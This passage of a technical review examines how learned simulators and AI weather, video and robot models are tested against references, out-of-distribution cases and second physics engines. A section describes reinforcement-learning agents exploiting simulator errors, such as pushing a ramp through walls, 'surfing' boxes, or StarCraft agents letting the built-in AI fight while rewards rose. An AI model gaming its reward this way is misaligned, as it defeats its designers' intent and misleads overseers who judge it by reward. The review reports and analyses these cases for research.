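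A realistic spectrum doesn't guarantee realistic dynamics, since random noise of the right strength at each wavelength would have the same spectrum. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models that generate ensembles with ECMWF's conventional ensemble. Three of them, AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, had realistic amounts of energy but did not show the expected transfer from small scales to large ones. AIFS-ENS and GenCast, which use noise with no spatial pattern, built up energy at short wavelengths. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based solver with a network, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometers.

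Chen and colleagues used forecasts from a single date and inferred the energy transfer from changes in the spectrum over time. A fall in small-scale energy could also mean that a model is damping noise in its starting state, so their evidence that energy builds up is stronger than their evidence about where it goes.

### When the reference produced the training data

A network that passes every test against its own training solver has learned that solver's dynamics, including any artifacts. For example, the three-point layer that copies the upwind solver would pass all these tests because it damps any disturbance just as the solver does.

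Li and colleagues used the same solver as their reference and to produce their training data. The solver's errors are probably small compared with those of the networks. Halving its resolution changed the flow by only about 1% after 80 steps, while the networks they kept for analysis were off by 32% to 111%. Their tests are therefore good at finding what the networks failed to learn from the solver, but they cannot reveal errors the networks copied from it.

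A different solver makes a more independent reference. ICON did not produce ERA5, so Pangu-Weather's disagreement with it is not just a failure to copy the training simulator. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) takes disturbances that grow quickly in FuXi, an AI model, and inserts them into WRF, a separate physics-based model, to see whether they grow there too. But conventional models share many approximations. Measurements can show whether a forecast was right, but they can't easily settle a disagreement about tiny disturbances, because nobody can rerun the atmosphere from a slightly different start.

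## Tests outside the range of the training data

A model can respond correctly to small disturbances and still fail in conditions its training data never covered. A test in such conditions, called an out-of-distribution test, can show whether the model learned a rule that holds beyond its examples, but that rule could describe the real world or only the simulator.

A pendulum simulator that uses the small-angle approximation gives every swing the same duration, however wide it is. This is nearly right for a release at 10 degrees, where a real pendulum takes only 0.2% longer than the simulated one. A model trained on simulated swings of up to 10 degrees would therefore learn from nearly correct timings. At 90 degrees, well outside that range, a real pendulum takes 18% longer than the simulated one.

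A release at 90 degrees would be a more extreme version of an event the model has seen in training. A model that only interpolates between stored examples will probably fail this test, while one that learned a rule extending beyond its data may pass.

Researchers can also put familiar events in new places or combinations. If the training data paired short pendulums with wide swings and long ones with narrow swings, the test could be a long pendulum with a wide swing. Passing shows that the model didn't tie each pattern to its original setting, but it doesn't show that the model learned a law, because it could have reused pieces it had already seen.

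Researchers can also change a physical parameter or law, for example by moving the pendulum to the moon. A model could know exactly how pendulums behave on earth and still fail, so a fair test gives the model some recordings from the moon. The test then measures whether the model can work out the new parameter or law from evidence.

As with held-out data, the training simulator can't serve as the reference, because a model that learned "every swing takes the same time" would get a perfect score at 90 degrees. Its prediction is 15% shorter than a real pendulum's swing time. The size of the error helps show its cause, because a model that copied the simulator's approximation will predict exactly the small-swing time, while one that only lacked examples at that angle could predict almost anything.

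### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a weather model on cyclones stronger than those in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. To make strong cyclones gray swans for FourCastNet, the researchers removed them from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and retrained the model from scratch.

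The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 and above. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They trained five networks on each of five training sets, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

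| Training set | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% at random, none with strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | The 25% with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Barely get below 980 hPa |
| One basin without strong cyclones (two sets: Western Pacific and North Atlantic) | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

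The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast the storms' tracks about as well as the others. But when a storm approached 988 hPa, they predicted almost no further strengthening. If the storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, they predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the Full networks reached Category 5, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

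A smaller training set can't explain this, because the networks that lost a random 25% did fine. The training data also still included low pressures, because Sun and colleagues left in storms outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. Those storms evidently didn't help. They get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of tropical heat and moisture, and their winds and pressure are related differently. Tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, and networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the Full ones on 3 of the 13 storms there.

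This failure shows no sign of a simulator artifact. All 25 networks learned from ERA5 and could have picked up its quirks, but only those trained without any strong tropical cyclones stalled, and they did so near the pressure at which Sun and colleagues had cut the data. This is what one would expect from networks that had no examples of stronger storms.

The Full networks' success is also weaker evidence of learned physics than it seems. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force toward a cyclone's center roughly balances the forces that push the wind outward:

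g·(slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f·V

V is the wind speed, r the distance from the center, g gravity and f a factor for the earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 meters per second at 50 kilometers from the center and a latitude of 20 degrees, the pressure surface must rise about 5.4 meters for each kilometer away from the center. ERA5's storms satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometers of the center. The Full networks could predict how strong a storm would get, but their winds and pressures were no closer to balance than those of the networks trained without strong cyclones.

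Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty with unseen cyclones, but they tested only FourCastNet, an older model that takes relatively little computing power to train. Each of the 25 networks still took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 cyclones. The operational models had received further training on HRES-fc0, the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. They learned how wind and pressure go together in HRES-fc0, but the spread of storm intensities in their forecasts stayed close to that of ERA5, their original training data. Because the two datasets differ in how intense their cyclones are, this result identifies where the models got their intensities. That makes it better evidence that a model learned something specific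 to its training data than a failure on an unseen storm.

### Dubai's record rain

On April 16, 2024, a storm flooded Dubai with nearly twice as much rain as the region had received in any 12-hour period in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked how AI models could have forecast it in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. A model might extrapolate from weaker storms in the same place, or it might reuse what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

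The table gives 12-hour rainfall averaged over a box of 100 by 100 kilometers around the city.

| | Peak rain |
|---|---|
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 mm |
| Highest in the region, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | 41 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

FuXi's one-day forecast easily exceeded the old regional maximum, although its five-day forecast looks like a failure to go beyond the training data. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the five-day error to blurring, which gets worse in FuXi as the forecast gets longer.

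The storm was much less unusual for the world as a whole. The training data contained many storms of the same type, between 20 and 50 degrees north, that brought as much rain or more. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues changed the data so that no such storm outside the Dubai area exceeded 30 mm, then trained GraphCast further on the changed data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

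Sun and colleagues consider this causal evidence for translocation. The experiment shows that data from other regions affect the Dubai forecast, but it's less clean than the cyclone experiment, which removed strong storms from the training data. Capping the storms' rain instead gives the network false evidence that rain stops increasing at 30 mm, however much moisture flows in. Even a network that could extrapolate might learn this false rule and apply it to Dubai. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the storms would settle the matter, but they say it would cost too much.

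They also found that, within a single six-hour step, GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai draws on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. Sound travels only about 6,500 kilometers in that time, so some of these influences can't be physical. They aren't necessary for translocation either, because GraphCast applies the same weights everywhere on the globe and can reuse a pattern without input from the place it came from.

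Strong evidence against extrapolation comes from storms within the global range of the training data. Sun and colleagues picked the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020–2023, with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included totals of up to 126 mm, but its five-day forecasts for these storms peaked at 30 to 60 mm. A model that underestimates events inside its training range this badly is unlikely to extrapolate well. A low forecast for an unprecedented storm may also have little to do with the storm being unprecedented.

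The Dubai storm doesn't help show whether a model learned the atmosphere or the physics code behind ERA5, because ECMWF's own model also forecast the storm fairly well. ERA5's rainfall is also uncertain. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 144 mm at Dubai Airport, but a measurement at one point can't be compared directly with an average over the box.

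### Record-breaking weather

Most studies test existing models on new record-breaking weather instead of retraining them. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts. Only a handful dealt explicitly with records, and most of those favored the physics-based models.

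The largest test, by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026), included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020 alone, counting each grid point separately. On ordinary days, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. On records, HRES was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated how many records would occur and how extreme they would be, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a limited ability to extrapolate.

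*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) replies that a good forecast can show the same growing error. Suppose 80% of the variance in temperature is predictable and 20% is random, with both parts normally distributed. The best single forecast is the predictable part. It averages 4 degrees above normal on days that turn out 5 degrees above, and 8 degrees above normal on days that turn out 10 degrees above. The shortfall doubles because days chosen for more extreme temperatures also tend to have a larger random part.

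This is right, but the selection effect alone doesn't explain why HRES did better. In the same example, a single run of a perfect physics-based model would consist of the predictable part plus a random part of its own, so it would also average 4 and 8 degrees on those days.

The choice of reference seems to matter more for temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, and larger errors when HRES-fc0 was. HRES predicted the intensity of wind records better with either reference. So the wind result probably reflects a real weakness of those AI models, while the temperature result depends at least as much on which dataset each forecast resembles as on forecast skill.

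They then tested four newer AI models that produce ensembles, using the records set over land in 2022. Their score penalizes both missed records and false alarms. In two-day heat forecasts, the AI models scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's conventional ensemble at the level of the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation is that of the yearly highs for the same place and month.

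The AI models' advantage grows outside the historical range, but much of it comes from false alarms by the conventional ensemble, which predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 cases of such heat, counting each grid cell and time separately. In those cases, forecasts from WeatherNext 2, one of the AI models, were 18% worse than the conventional ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the thresholds come from ERA5, so the conventional ensemble may score worse simply because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's. Their results are evidence against the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records, but they're weak evidence about the most extreme heat.

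A local record is a poor definition of unfamiliar weather because similar conditions may have occurred elsewhere, as with the Dubai storm. A model can also sometimes do well by predicting what usually happens. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 and set records for falling temperatures. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival better than conventional models did, possibly because they had learned how fast such fronts typically move, but they missed the extreme temperature contrast, which was the unusual part.

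Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, look at how the variables in a forecast fit together. Their benchmark contains 820 heat waves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones from 2022–2025, and 6,317 forecasts to make of them. It calculates 25 physical quantities, such as the inflow of moisture or the warmth of a cyclone's core, from both the forecast and ERA5. Each error E becomes a score:

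score = 100·exp[−(E/S)²]

S is a fixed tolerance for that quantity. An error equal to the tolerance scores 37, and an error half that size scores 78. For the cyclone Meari, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 weather variables, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. None of the six AI models and one conventional model was best at everything. Aurora had the most accurate circulation near the center of cyclones, and GraphCast had the most accurate warm core.

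These scores can reveal when a model's winds and pressures are physically inconsistent with each other, as in the FourCastNet forecasts. However, most of the events are extreme but not unprecedented, and a model also scores better if it copies ERA5's own departures from physical balance.

### Video models and simulated physics

Weather records rarely allow a clean test because nobody controls how new data differ from old, but researchers who build a simulated world can choose the differences. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (November 2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple two-dimensional physics and tested them inside and outside the training range. The generators were nearly perfect inside it. They also handled new combinations of familiar objects if the training data covered enough combinations, but they failed on speeds and sizes outside the training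 range.

*FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) uses the term "case-based generalization" for the pattern that Kang and colleagues found, in which the generator imitates the most similar training examples. Color counts most toward similarity, followed by size, speed and shape, so a generator that had seen only red balls and blue squares should treat a blue ball like a blue square. This would explain why training on more combinations helps, since the training data is then more likely to include a suitable example.

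The simulator supplied both the training videos and the correct answers, so this test measured whether the generators had learned the simulator's laws. They failed it outside the range of their training data. That failure doesn't show that they learned the simulator's errors, because a generator that had copied the simulator's program exactly would have passed.

Newer video models can take a robot's actions as input, and some accept an earlier recording as evidence of how a machine behaves. Testers can therefore change a physical law and give the model a recording from which to infer the change.

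### Holding out whole laws

Gu and Yan's FoLaSim, built on the robot simulator MuJoCo, separates a machine's form from its law. The form is how its parts look and connect, and the law is how it moves in response to forces. For a pendulum of mass m and length L, the law is

angular acceleration = torque/(m·L²) − (g/L)·sin θ

where θ is the angle from vertical. Doubling the mass leaves a free swing unchanged but halves the response to a given torque. Two pendulums can therefore look identical and swing identically, and still obey different laws. FoLaSim creates such pairs for more complicated machines by scaling the density of every moving part. It also creates machines that look different but follow the same law.

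Gu and Yan use these pairs to test which evidence a model relies on. The model must forecast how a machine will behave under a law absent from training. It receives a recording of either a different-looking machine under the same law or the same machine under a different law. A model that learned to infer laws should forecast more accurately with the recording that has the matching law.

Small networks trained on FoLaSim's data did benefit from a recording with the right law. Without a recording, their errors were 7 to 34 thousandths of a radian, depending on the type of machine. A recording of a different-looking machine with the right law reduced the errors to 2 to 5 thousandths. A recording of the right machine with the wrong law helped little. These networks had the advantage of exact positions and a map from one machine's coordinates to the other's. Networks that saw only images and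 forces also benefited from the right law, but less.

A network could forecast well without following a single law. One had an average error of only 0.0031 radians, but when Gu and Yan fitted the best single law to its forecasts and applied that law to new motions, the law left 0.38 newton-meters of torque unexplained. For motion from MuJoCo itself, the figure was 0.0083 newton-meters.

The four recent video models in the study, LingBot-VA, BWM, Ctrl-World and Cosmos3-Nano, all failed to adjust to a changed law. The models that accept a recording benefited more from a recording of a similar-looking machine than from one of a machine that followed the right law, which fits what Kang and colleagues found. Two of the models predicted almost no motion. A motionless forecast looks the same for every machine with a given law, so LingBot-VA seemed to transfer the law from one machine to another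 until Gu and Yan compared its forecasts with the true motion.

None of the four models had trained on these abstract machines, so the test gave them unfamiliar images as well as a new law. Ctrl-World drew a robot arm across the picture, and BWM also added arms. Much of the failure may come from the images. Gu and Yan suggest using robots closer to the models' training data, which would be a fairer test of whether the models can learn a new law.

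Varied training data seem to matter a great deal. Gu and Yan trained a small model of a six-joint robot arm on many combinations of masses and motor properties. Given 18 seconds of recorded motion from an arm, it predicted that arm's next three seconds of motion with an error of 0.06 degrees. The error was 0.27 degrees without a recording and 0.48 degrees with a recording from a differently configured arm. The model clearly used the recording, but the same network did not when trained on a single configuration.

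When the arm carried payloads outside the training range, the learned model's error rose from 0.063 to 0.085 degrees. The error of Genesis, a physics engine tuned on the same recordings, also rose, from 0.029 to 0.038. Genesis already contains the equations of motion, so it has no training range to leave. These payloads were therefore probably harder to predict in general, which would explain at least part of the learned model's increase.

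All of these laws are still MuJoCo's. For example, MuJoCo scales the stiffness of a contact with the mass of the objects, so doubling an object's density doesn't make it sink further into a surface, whereas on real rubber it would. A model that learned this rule could pass every MuJoCo test with changed densities and still be wrong about rubber.

Gu and Yan therefore finish by testing a model on a real arm after training it only in simulation. On large sideways reaches, its average error over three seconds was 0.23 degrees, compared with 3.06 for a baseline that assumes the arm's state stays constant. Training on varied simulated dynamics gave consistently better predictions than training on one standard setting. In all three reaching tasks, the model also selected the available command duration that scored best on a combination of speed and accuracy.

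This is good evidence that the model's predictions carry over to a real arm, but it doesn't test whether the model can infer a new law, because the model received no recording of the arm. Attaching a 47-gram wrench increased the model's error by only 0.02 degrees. The arm's motors hold it to the commanded position and work harder when it carries more weight, so the wrench moved the arm by just 0.33 degrees while clearly increasing the load on the shoulder motor. The model predicts positions and isn't given the load, so it could pass this test without learning anything about the wrench's weight.

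## Moving a model to a second simulator

Roboticists check whether a policy depends on how one simulator handles contact by running it unchanged in a second physics engine. This sim-to-sim test is much cheaper than a trial on a real robot, and a fall can't damage any hardware.

Physics engines approximate contact differently. When two simulated bodies overlap, MuJoCo pushes them apart gradually over several time steps, while Nvidia's PhysX normally removes the whole overlap within one. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) notes that MuJoCo also has stricter friction and damping defaults than Isaac Lab, a training program built on PhysX. A policy that relies on one engine's treatment of contact will probably do worse in the other.

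The drop can be very large. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot imitate 14 recorded motions. A run failed if the average distance between the robot's body and the recording ever exceeded half a meter. The table gives the success rates.

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
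| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

These policies clearly depended on the simulator they had trained in, but not necessarily on its contact solver. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet policies transferred less successfully between them than between Isaac Sim and Genesis, which has its own solver. Other settings probably explain part of the drop.

A policy trained in all three simulators at once succeeded 56% of the time in MuJoCo, 53 percentage points better than training in Isaac Sim alone but only 6 points better than training in Isaac Gym alone. Lei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for mixing simulators. They assume that some mixture of the simulators is closer to the real world than any single one is. That may not hold when the simulators all share an approximation. For example, if they all treat the robot's links as rigid,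 any mixture of them will too, even if the real links bend.

A pass also can't show whether a policy relies on an approximation that both simulators share. Such a policy is as likely to pass as one that doesn't rely on it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For example, *AGILE* (2026), which describes a training system for humanoids, reports that some policies produced motions too aggressive for real motors to follow. A second simulator won't reveal this problem if its simulated motors are equally idealized. *GBC* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating a successful run in MuJoCo as confirmation that a policy had not overfitted to Isaac Sim. The run makes some kinds of overfitting less likely, but it can't rule out reliance on errors common to both simulators.

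### Finding the cause of a drop

A policy may also fail in the second engine because of a badly set parameter. *SKooP* (2026) reports that Isaac Gym sets the rotor inertia of a legged robot's motors to zero by default, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. Rotor inertia is the resistance of a motor's spinning parts to changes in speed. With a small positive value, the policy worked in MuJoCo, though it followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

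When a policy does worse in a second simulator, researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one setting at a time. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that reached its target in 70% of trials in its training environment but only 46% in MuJoCo. The training environment assumed that the joints follow velocity commands instantly and exactly. To test whether a badly tuned motor controller caused the drop, the researchers tried a range of controller settings. Success in MuJoCo stayed 20 to 25 points lower across that range, which suggests that the policy had learned to rely on perfect tracking.

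The same approach works within a single engine. Zhou, Wu and colleagues examined RoboTwin, a benchmark for robot arms that runs on PhysX, in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026). In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted this as the policy's failure.

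The cause was a false contact between the can and the basket's thin wall. Because of a fixed threshold in its collision detection, PhysX registered an overlap, typically about 21.5 millimeters, when the two weren't touching. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second. With a 2-millisecond step, the required speed would double. A real can's motion doesn't depend on a program's time step, so a result that changes this much with the step size is probably an artifact.

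Zhou and colleagues then placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, without a robot, and varied the engine and its settings:

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.8 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 |
| PhysX, bodies separate at 0.1 m/s or less | 0% | 0.1 |
| MuJoCo, default contacts (20 ms time constant) | 5% | 0.6 |
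| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts (8 ms time constant) | 42% | 2.0 |

Changing a setting could affect the result as much as changing the engine. Extra solver iterations, which should make a solution more accurate, nearly doubled the exit speed because the solver was correcting an overlap that didn't exist.

The policy had not learned to exploit this error. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. With a smaller collision-detection threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89. A performance drop in a second engine can therefore come from an artifact in that engine rather than a flaw in the policy.

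### Policies that exploited simulator errors

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, can produce a policy that exploits a simulator's errors. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues collected stories of unexpected solutions from artificial evolution. In one, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground. Such strange behavior doesn't prove that the simulator is wrong, since a real robot might be able to do the same.

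*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, describes clearer cases. In a hide-and-seek game built in MuJoCo, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Surfing worked because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground.

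Both tricks are obvious to anyone who watches the game, but they don't show up as a problem in the reward. In another case, researchers training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II saw the rewards rise and thought training was going well. When they looked at the agents' behavior, they found that the agents ran out of the area they controlled, and the game's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting.

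Learned simulators have the same weakness. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy for the game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The policy learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting and could extinguish fireballs as they formed, which the real game doesn't allow. They explained that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it steers toward states far from the network's training data, where the network is wrong.

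Watching the policy reveals an exploit only if the exploit looks odd. Navigation agents that slid along simulated walls were fairly easy to spot once someone knew to look, but a walking gait that depends on slightly wrong friction could look normal. That problem may not appear until the policy runs in a second simulator.

### An audit of a learned simulator

This happened in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026), which examined the Robotic World Model. The model is a published neural network that predicts how ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will move. It takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, 50 times per simulated second. A policy trains inside it on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

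Singh rebuilt the network, trained many versions on ten recorded episodes of simulated walking, and measured their errors on episodes not used in training. Singh compared teacher forcing, which gives the network the true previous state at every step, with rollout training, which makes it continue from its own predictions. Singh also tried training on one step instead of eight, and deleting the smallest 30% of a network's weights to reduce the computation needed to run it.

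| Design choice | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Error with one-step training, relative to eight-step | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Skill left after deleting 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

Skill here means the network's advantage over a forecast that nothing will change, so a negative figure means the network did worse than that forecast. Teacher forcing, one-step training and the smaller network all did badly over the two seconds that a policy uses. Checking only one step ahead would have missed this, because at that range the two training methods did better than their alternatives and the smaller network was nearly as good as the original.

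The reason is that a network's errors in a rollout carry over into its later predictions. In networks trained one step ahead, a small error grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or 3.4-fold over two seconds. In networks trained on eight steps, it shrank at a rate of 0.43 per second, to 42% of its original size over the same period. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because small errors also grew in the published network, which was still fairly accurate.

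The published network also estimates its own uncertainty. It makes five predictions at each step, and policy training subtracts their disagreement from the reward to steer the policy away from states that the network predicts poorly. At 100 steps, the disagreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the true error, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate.

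Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps to reach 68% coverage. A larger penalty could correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows during the rollout. The factor grows partly because all five predictions start from the same averaged state at every step, so their disagreement can't accumulate as the errors do. When each prediction continued from its own previous one instead, coverage rose to 33%.

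### Accurate simulators that gave bad policies

To test policies, Singh built a MuJoCo model of the robot by hand. A walking policy released by the Robotic World Model's developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. Singh then trained new policies inside three of the rebuilt networks. These policies earned more reward during training than one trained inside the published network, but they fell in every MuJoCo episode.

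The rebuilt networks learned from recorded data that contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of the episodes they generated ended in one. The failed policies also visited states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those the developers' policy visits. The penalty for uncertain predictions might have discouraged this, but the rebuilt networks lacked it. The policies earned high reward in the learned simulator and fell constantly outside it, which is good evidence that they had exploited its errors.

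Singh's next experiment is harder to explain. Singh trained the published network further on data from the MuJoCo model, producing 18 copies, and then trained two or three policies inside each. All 18 copies predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet the policies trained in 13 of them mostly failed to walk in MuJoCo. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause these failures.

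Ranking the simulators by short-range error put some of the worst ones first. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all produced policies that failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error. The 100-step error had a correlation of only 0.16 with how well the policies walked, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.65, so that error could be anything from misleading to fairly useful.

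The policies may have exploited new errors in the copies, but the uncertainty penalty is another possible explanation. The five predictions disagreed more in most of the copies, so walking brought a larger penalty. Singh suggests this explanation but did not test it. In a separate network trained from scratch on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, the penalty did outweigh any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode at once. Such a policy fails because of how training scored it, which doesn't show that the network learned false physics.

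Singh got better results by running the developers' walking policy inside each of the 19 simulators (the original and its copies) and recording how well it followed commands and how much the five predictions disagreed. The rankings from these two measures had correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with how well the simulators' own policies walked. Both measures did significantly better than eight-step error, but eight-step error was a weak comparison because its ranking was partly reversed.

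This was a secondary test, and the main questions Singh had registered in advance remained unsettled. All 19 simulators came from one original, so the check may only measure how much each copy differed from it, in which case it might not work on unrelated simulators. The check also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

Singh, an independent author, did the whole audit alone, with AI assistance and a 2017 laptop. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, all in simulation. The MuJoCo model used as ground truth is an approximation, and Singh tuned it to the same simulated recording that the rebuilt networks learned from. Even the better new policies were immature and fell often. The audit is strong evidence that low short-range error doesn't guarantee a useful simulator, but weak evidence about which policies would walk on a real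 ANYmal D.

### How well a second engine predicts the real robot

Many teams test policies in a second simulator to decide which ones to try on a real robot. *Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024) trained walking policies in Isaac Gym that then worked in MuJoCo and on two real humanoids. *Booster Lab* (2026) adds a test in a third simulator, Webots, before the real robot.

Gu and colleagues first adjusted the MuJoCo model in Humanoid-Gym to match the leg movements of the real robots, so it was not an independent check. The adjustment makes the model more useful for those robots, but its realism comes partly from the measurements. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) cites Humanoid-Gym as having demonstrated that MuJoCo is more realistic than Isaac Gym, but Humanoid-Gym showed only that a calibrated MuJoCo model was closer to particular robots. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) likewise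 attributes reliable transfer from its MuJoCo model to extensive measurement of the robot.

Successful demonstrations don't show how often the second simulator correctly predicts whether a policy will work on a real robot. Humanoid-Gym gives no success counts for its real robots. Lei and colleagues report that all the policies they ran on a real G1 worked, and AGILE reports the same for its five tasks, but both give numerical scores only for simulation. Wu, Guo and colleagues call their MuJoCo score a reliable proxy for performance on a real four-legged robot (*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, 2026). The type of policy that scored best in MuJoCo crossed snow, sand and 30-centimeter obstacles on the real robot.

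Judging such a score also requires real trials of policies that did badly in the second engine. If those policies walk on the real robot just as often as the ones that passed, the test is useless. Teams rarely collect this evidence because they avoid running policies they expect to fall.

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, did compare rankings. They trained policies for the G1 in Isaac Gym, then scored them with the same reward in MuJoCo and on the real robot:

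| Test | Policies | Correlation between MuJoCo and robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place | 13 | below 0.25 |
| Disturbed walking, overall performance | 5 | 1.0 |
| Disturbed walking, stability only | 5 | −0.3 |

In one of the three comparisons, MuJoCo predicted well how the policies ranked on the real robot. The last two comparisons used the same five policies and differed only in the reward, so whether MuJoCo seemed reliable depended on which reward the researchers measured. The disturbances also differed, since the real robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, while the simulated one had random forces applied to its feet and ankles.

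These results don't give a general success rate for sim-to-sim tests. Only five policies were tested, all from late in training, when the reward had leveled off. They may have been so similar that ranking them would be hard even with a good simulator. A second engine could still help reject policies that fall over immediately, which is easier than choosing the best of several that walk.

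## Running simulator-trained robots in the real world

In zero-shot transfer, engineers train a policy only in simulation and run it on a real robot without further training. Success is strong evidence that the policy is useful, because the robot faces real friction, delays and sensor noise, including any that the simulator's builders forgot. It is weaker evidence about what the policy learned, because a policy can often do its task even if the simulator modeled the robot inaccurately.

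Suppose a policy has to bring a robot's hand to a target. At each step, the policy measures the remaining distance and commands a move of half that distance. In the simulator, the hand moves exactly as far as commanded, so the distance halves each time. The real hand moves b times as far as commanded, which multiplies the distance by 1 − b/2. If b is 3, the hand overshoots and ends up half as far away on the other side, so it approaches the target as quickly as it did in the simulator. The policy eventually succeeds for any b between 0 and 4, so a successful trial shows only that b is in that range, not that it is 1 as in the simulator.

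The term "zero-shot" also describes only the policy's training. Engineers often use real measurements to build or tune the simulator first.

### Randomizing, fitting and correcting the simulator

Domain randomization trains the policy on many versions of the simulator. Write λ for a list of simulator parameters such as masses and friction coefficients, P for the distribution from which the engineers draw them, and J(π, λ) for the expected reward of policy π in the simulator with those parameters. Training looks for

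π* = argmax over π of E[J(π, λ)], with λ drawn from P

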